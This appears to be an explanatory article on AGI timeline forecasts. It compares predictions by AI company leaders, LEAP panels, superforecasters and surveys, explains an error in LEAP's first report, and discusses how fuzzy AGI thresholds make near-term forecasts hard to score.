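| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, without a definition | Probably by January 2029 |
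| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety | February 2026 | AGI | Median 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

LEAP's definition is strict. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

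The 2050 date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation combines median answers to separate questions.

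Definitions don't explain all of the gap. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders want to promote their work and have usually been too optimistic. But they also see new systems first, and their forecasts of recent progress have been among the most accurate. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about dates.

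Forecasters with good records also disagree. Using Metaculus' definition of AGI, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave it a 25% chance of arriving by about 2047. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of highly successful forecasters, gave it a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, which may explain part of the difference. Samotsvety's members also followed AI more closely, although 80,000 Hours warns that people who choose to follow AI may be more inclined to expect a lot from it.

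The tournament's superforecasters and the LEAP superforecasters of 2026 are easier to compare. The LEAP group's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, up from the tournament group's 25% in 2022, even though LEAP's definition is demanding. This suggests that superforecasters have moved toward the people who expect AGI sooner, but they remain far from the company leaders.

The clearest evidence of growing agreement comes from questions that LEAP asked the same people twice. In mid-2025 and again about nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.

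The experts' forecasts also became more alike, with the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rising from 38% to 53%. But people who agree on how much AI will matter in 2040 can still expect AGI in different decades.

Over a longer period, both camps have moved earlier. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observes that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, while those with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30. Now "short" can mean within five years, and many people with "long" timelines say 10 to 20. The gap between the camps has narrowed in years, but the late camp still expects to wait several times as long as the early one.

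### The error in LEAP's first report

LEAP's first report, published in 2025, described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. According to the report, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

LEAP had instead asked the experts to predict what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote can be 90% sure that she will win the election.

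The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her expected share is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. That is her best answer if the institute scores squared errors, as it planned. If it scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 10%, because that is the more likely result. If she misread the question as asking for a probability, as one superforecaster on the panel later said he had, she would answer 30%.

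Two readers found the mistake, and the institute corrected the report and its public summary. In the corrected versions, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question because people may never agree on which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives it a result against which to score forecasts. It added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. One of the readers accepted the case for a scorable question but wanted LEAP to ask for the plain probability as well.

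The error could have made it look as if the experts had pushed their dates for AGI back by about nine years, when they had actually raised their estimates of AI's impact. Someone making the error would have read the earlier 23% as the chance of something close to AGI by 2030, whereas the experts' 2026 answers implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

LEAP's 2026 question on AGI also depends on what panellists later decide, but experts estimate the probability that a majority will agree AGI has arrived, so the question has only one sensible reading. Their answers still combine a belief about whether AGI will arrive with a belief about whether the panel will recognise it, so an expert who is sure that AGI will arrive but expects her colleagues to deny it has to give a low probability.

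### A threshold that blurs

Ord argues that AGI is a useful idea from a distance and becomes less useful as it gets closer. He compares forecasters to hikers climbing toward a cloud on a mountain. From below, they can see where the cloud is and plan for it. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered the cloud, though they will all agree later that they are above it.

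By 2026 some people thought AGI had already arrived. Ord mentions a *Nature* article from that February arguing that the best existing systems should count. He would set a higher standard but accepts that the matter is debatable. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek report on a Bloomberg article.

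In October the website Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

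Two-thirds of respondents therefore thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years. That is much earlier than the forecasts in Grace's surveys and LEAP, but the sample is small and the definition is easier to meet. More than half (52.4%) also thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery. If their answers were consistent, at least 18% of respondents expect that discovery within five years.

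An unclear threshold for AGI hardly affects how distant forecasts are judged, but it can make near ones hard to judge. Suppose some experts eventually say that AGI arrived in 2026 and others say 2032. A forecast of 2030 made in 1980 would be four years too late or two years too early, which is excellent for a lead time of fifty years. A forecast of 2029 made in 2025 would be three years too late or three years too early, on a lead time of only four years. Nobody could call it accurate or inaccurate until the experts agreed.

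People can disagree just as much about what AI can already do. LEAP's "slow" scenario for 2030 included AI that can do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. One critic put the chance of AI reaching this level by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought it already had.

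Ord defined transformative AI loosely and gave three examples of the change he had in mind: AI becomes able to take over from humanity, half of all people become permanently unemployable, or technological progress doubles in speed. One reader criticised him for not giving a more exact definition. The reader thought people would argue for years about whether any of the three had happened, and that they might happen at quite different times.

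Ord replied that he knew of no exact definition suited to estimating how long people have left to prepare. A milestone such as replacing 99% of remote workers is easier to check, but its date depends on the last few jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons, whatever AI can do. A forecaster would then have to predict the law on professional responsibility as well as the progress of AI.

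### What can be tested before AGI arrives

Researchers can compare a forecaster's revisions with the earlier forecast even before the outcome is known. Kokotajlo's distribution gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 35% chance of arriving in the four years after that. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029 and he has learned nothing else, he should rule out the first 28%. Half of the remaining 72% is 36%, almost what he gave to those four years, so his new median should be about January 2033.

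In early 2026 his median was four years away, and if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, it would be four years away again. His original forecast requires him to move the date in this way, though critics would probably accuse him of doing so. If AGI still hasn't arrived by January 2033, his median wait should grow to more than four years. Without other evidence, he would need to explain moving the date much further than this, or not moving it at all.

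The changes in Grace's surveys are also compatible with sensible forecasting. Rational forecasters can't expect to revise in a particular direction, but they can still revise in the same direction three times in a row, as the researchers' median did when it moved earlier. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen one time in four. The fitted line also reaches an expected wait of zero in about 2031, so researchers who expected their dates to keep moving at that pace should not have said 2042 in 2024.

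The largest revision, twelve years between 2022 and 2023, isn't suspiciously large either. Squared changes should on average match the fall in variance, so if the standard deviation was 40 years in 2022, it would only have to fall to about 38 to justify a twelve-year change, because 40² − 12² is close to 38². A standard deviation of 40 years isn't an extreme assumption, since the researchers' combined 80% ranges ran from a few years ahead to centuries.

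Forecasts of AGI can be partly scored as their early dates pass, but the score depends on who judges whether AGI has arrived. 80,000 Hours estimates that in January 2025, AI company leaders put the chance of AGI by 2026 at 25%. If 2026 ends without AGI, that forecast gets a log score of −ln(0.75), or 0.29 (lower is better), while a 1% forecast gets 0.01. But more than a fifth of the researchers in the October poll would say that AGI has already arrived. By their judgement, the 25% forecast scores 1.4 and the 1% forecast scores 4.6.

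When two forecasts of the same event differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference. Grace's medians from 2016 and 2024 are 19 years apart, so at least one will miss by nine and a half years or more, whenever machines can do every task. The Metaculus medians from 2020 and early 2025 are about 39 years apart, so at least one will miss by 19 years or more. A miss of that size wouldn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because their ranges were wide. The difference also doesn't show which forecast is further off. The later forecasts drew on more evidence, but in the speech surveys the oldest forecast of human-level transcription was the closest.
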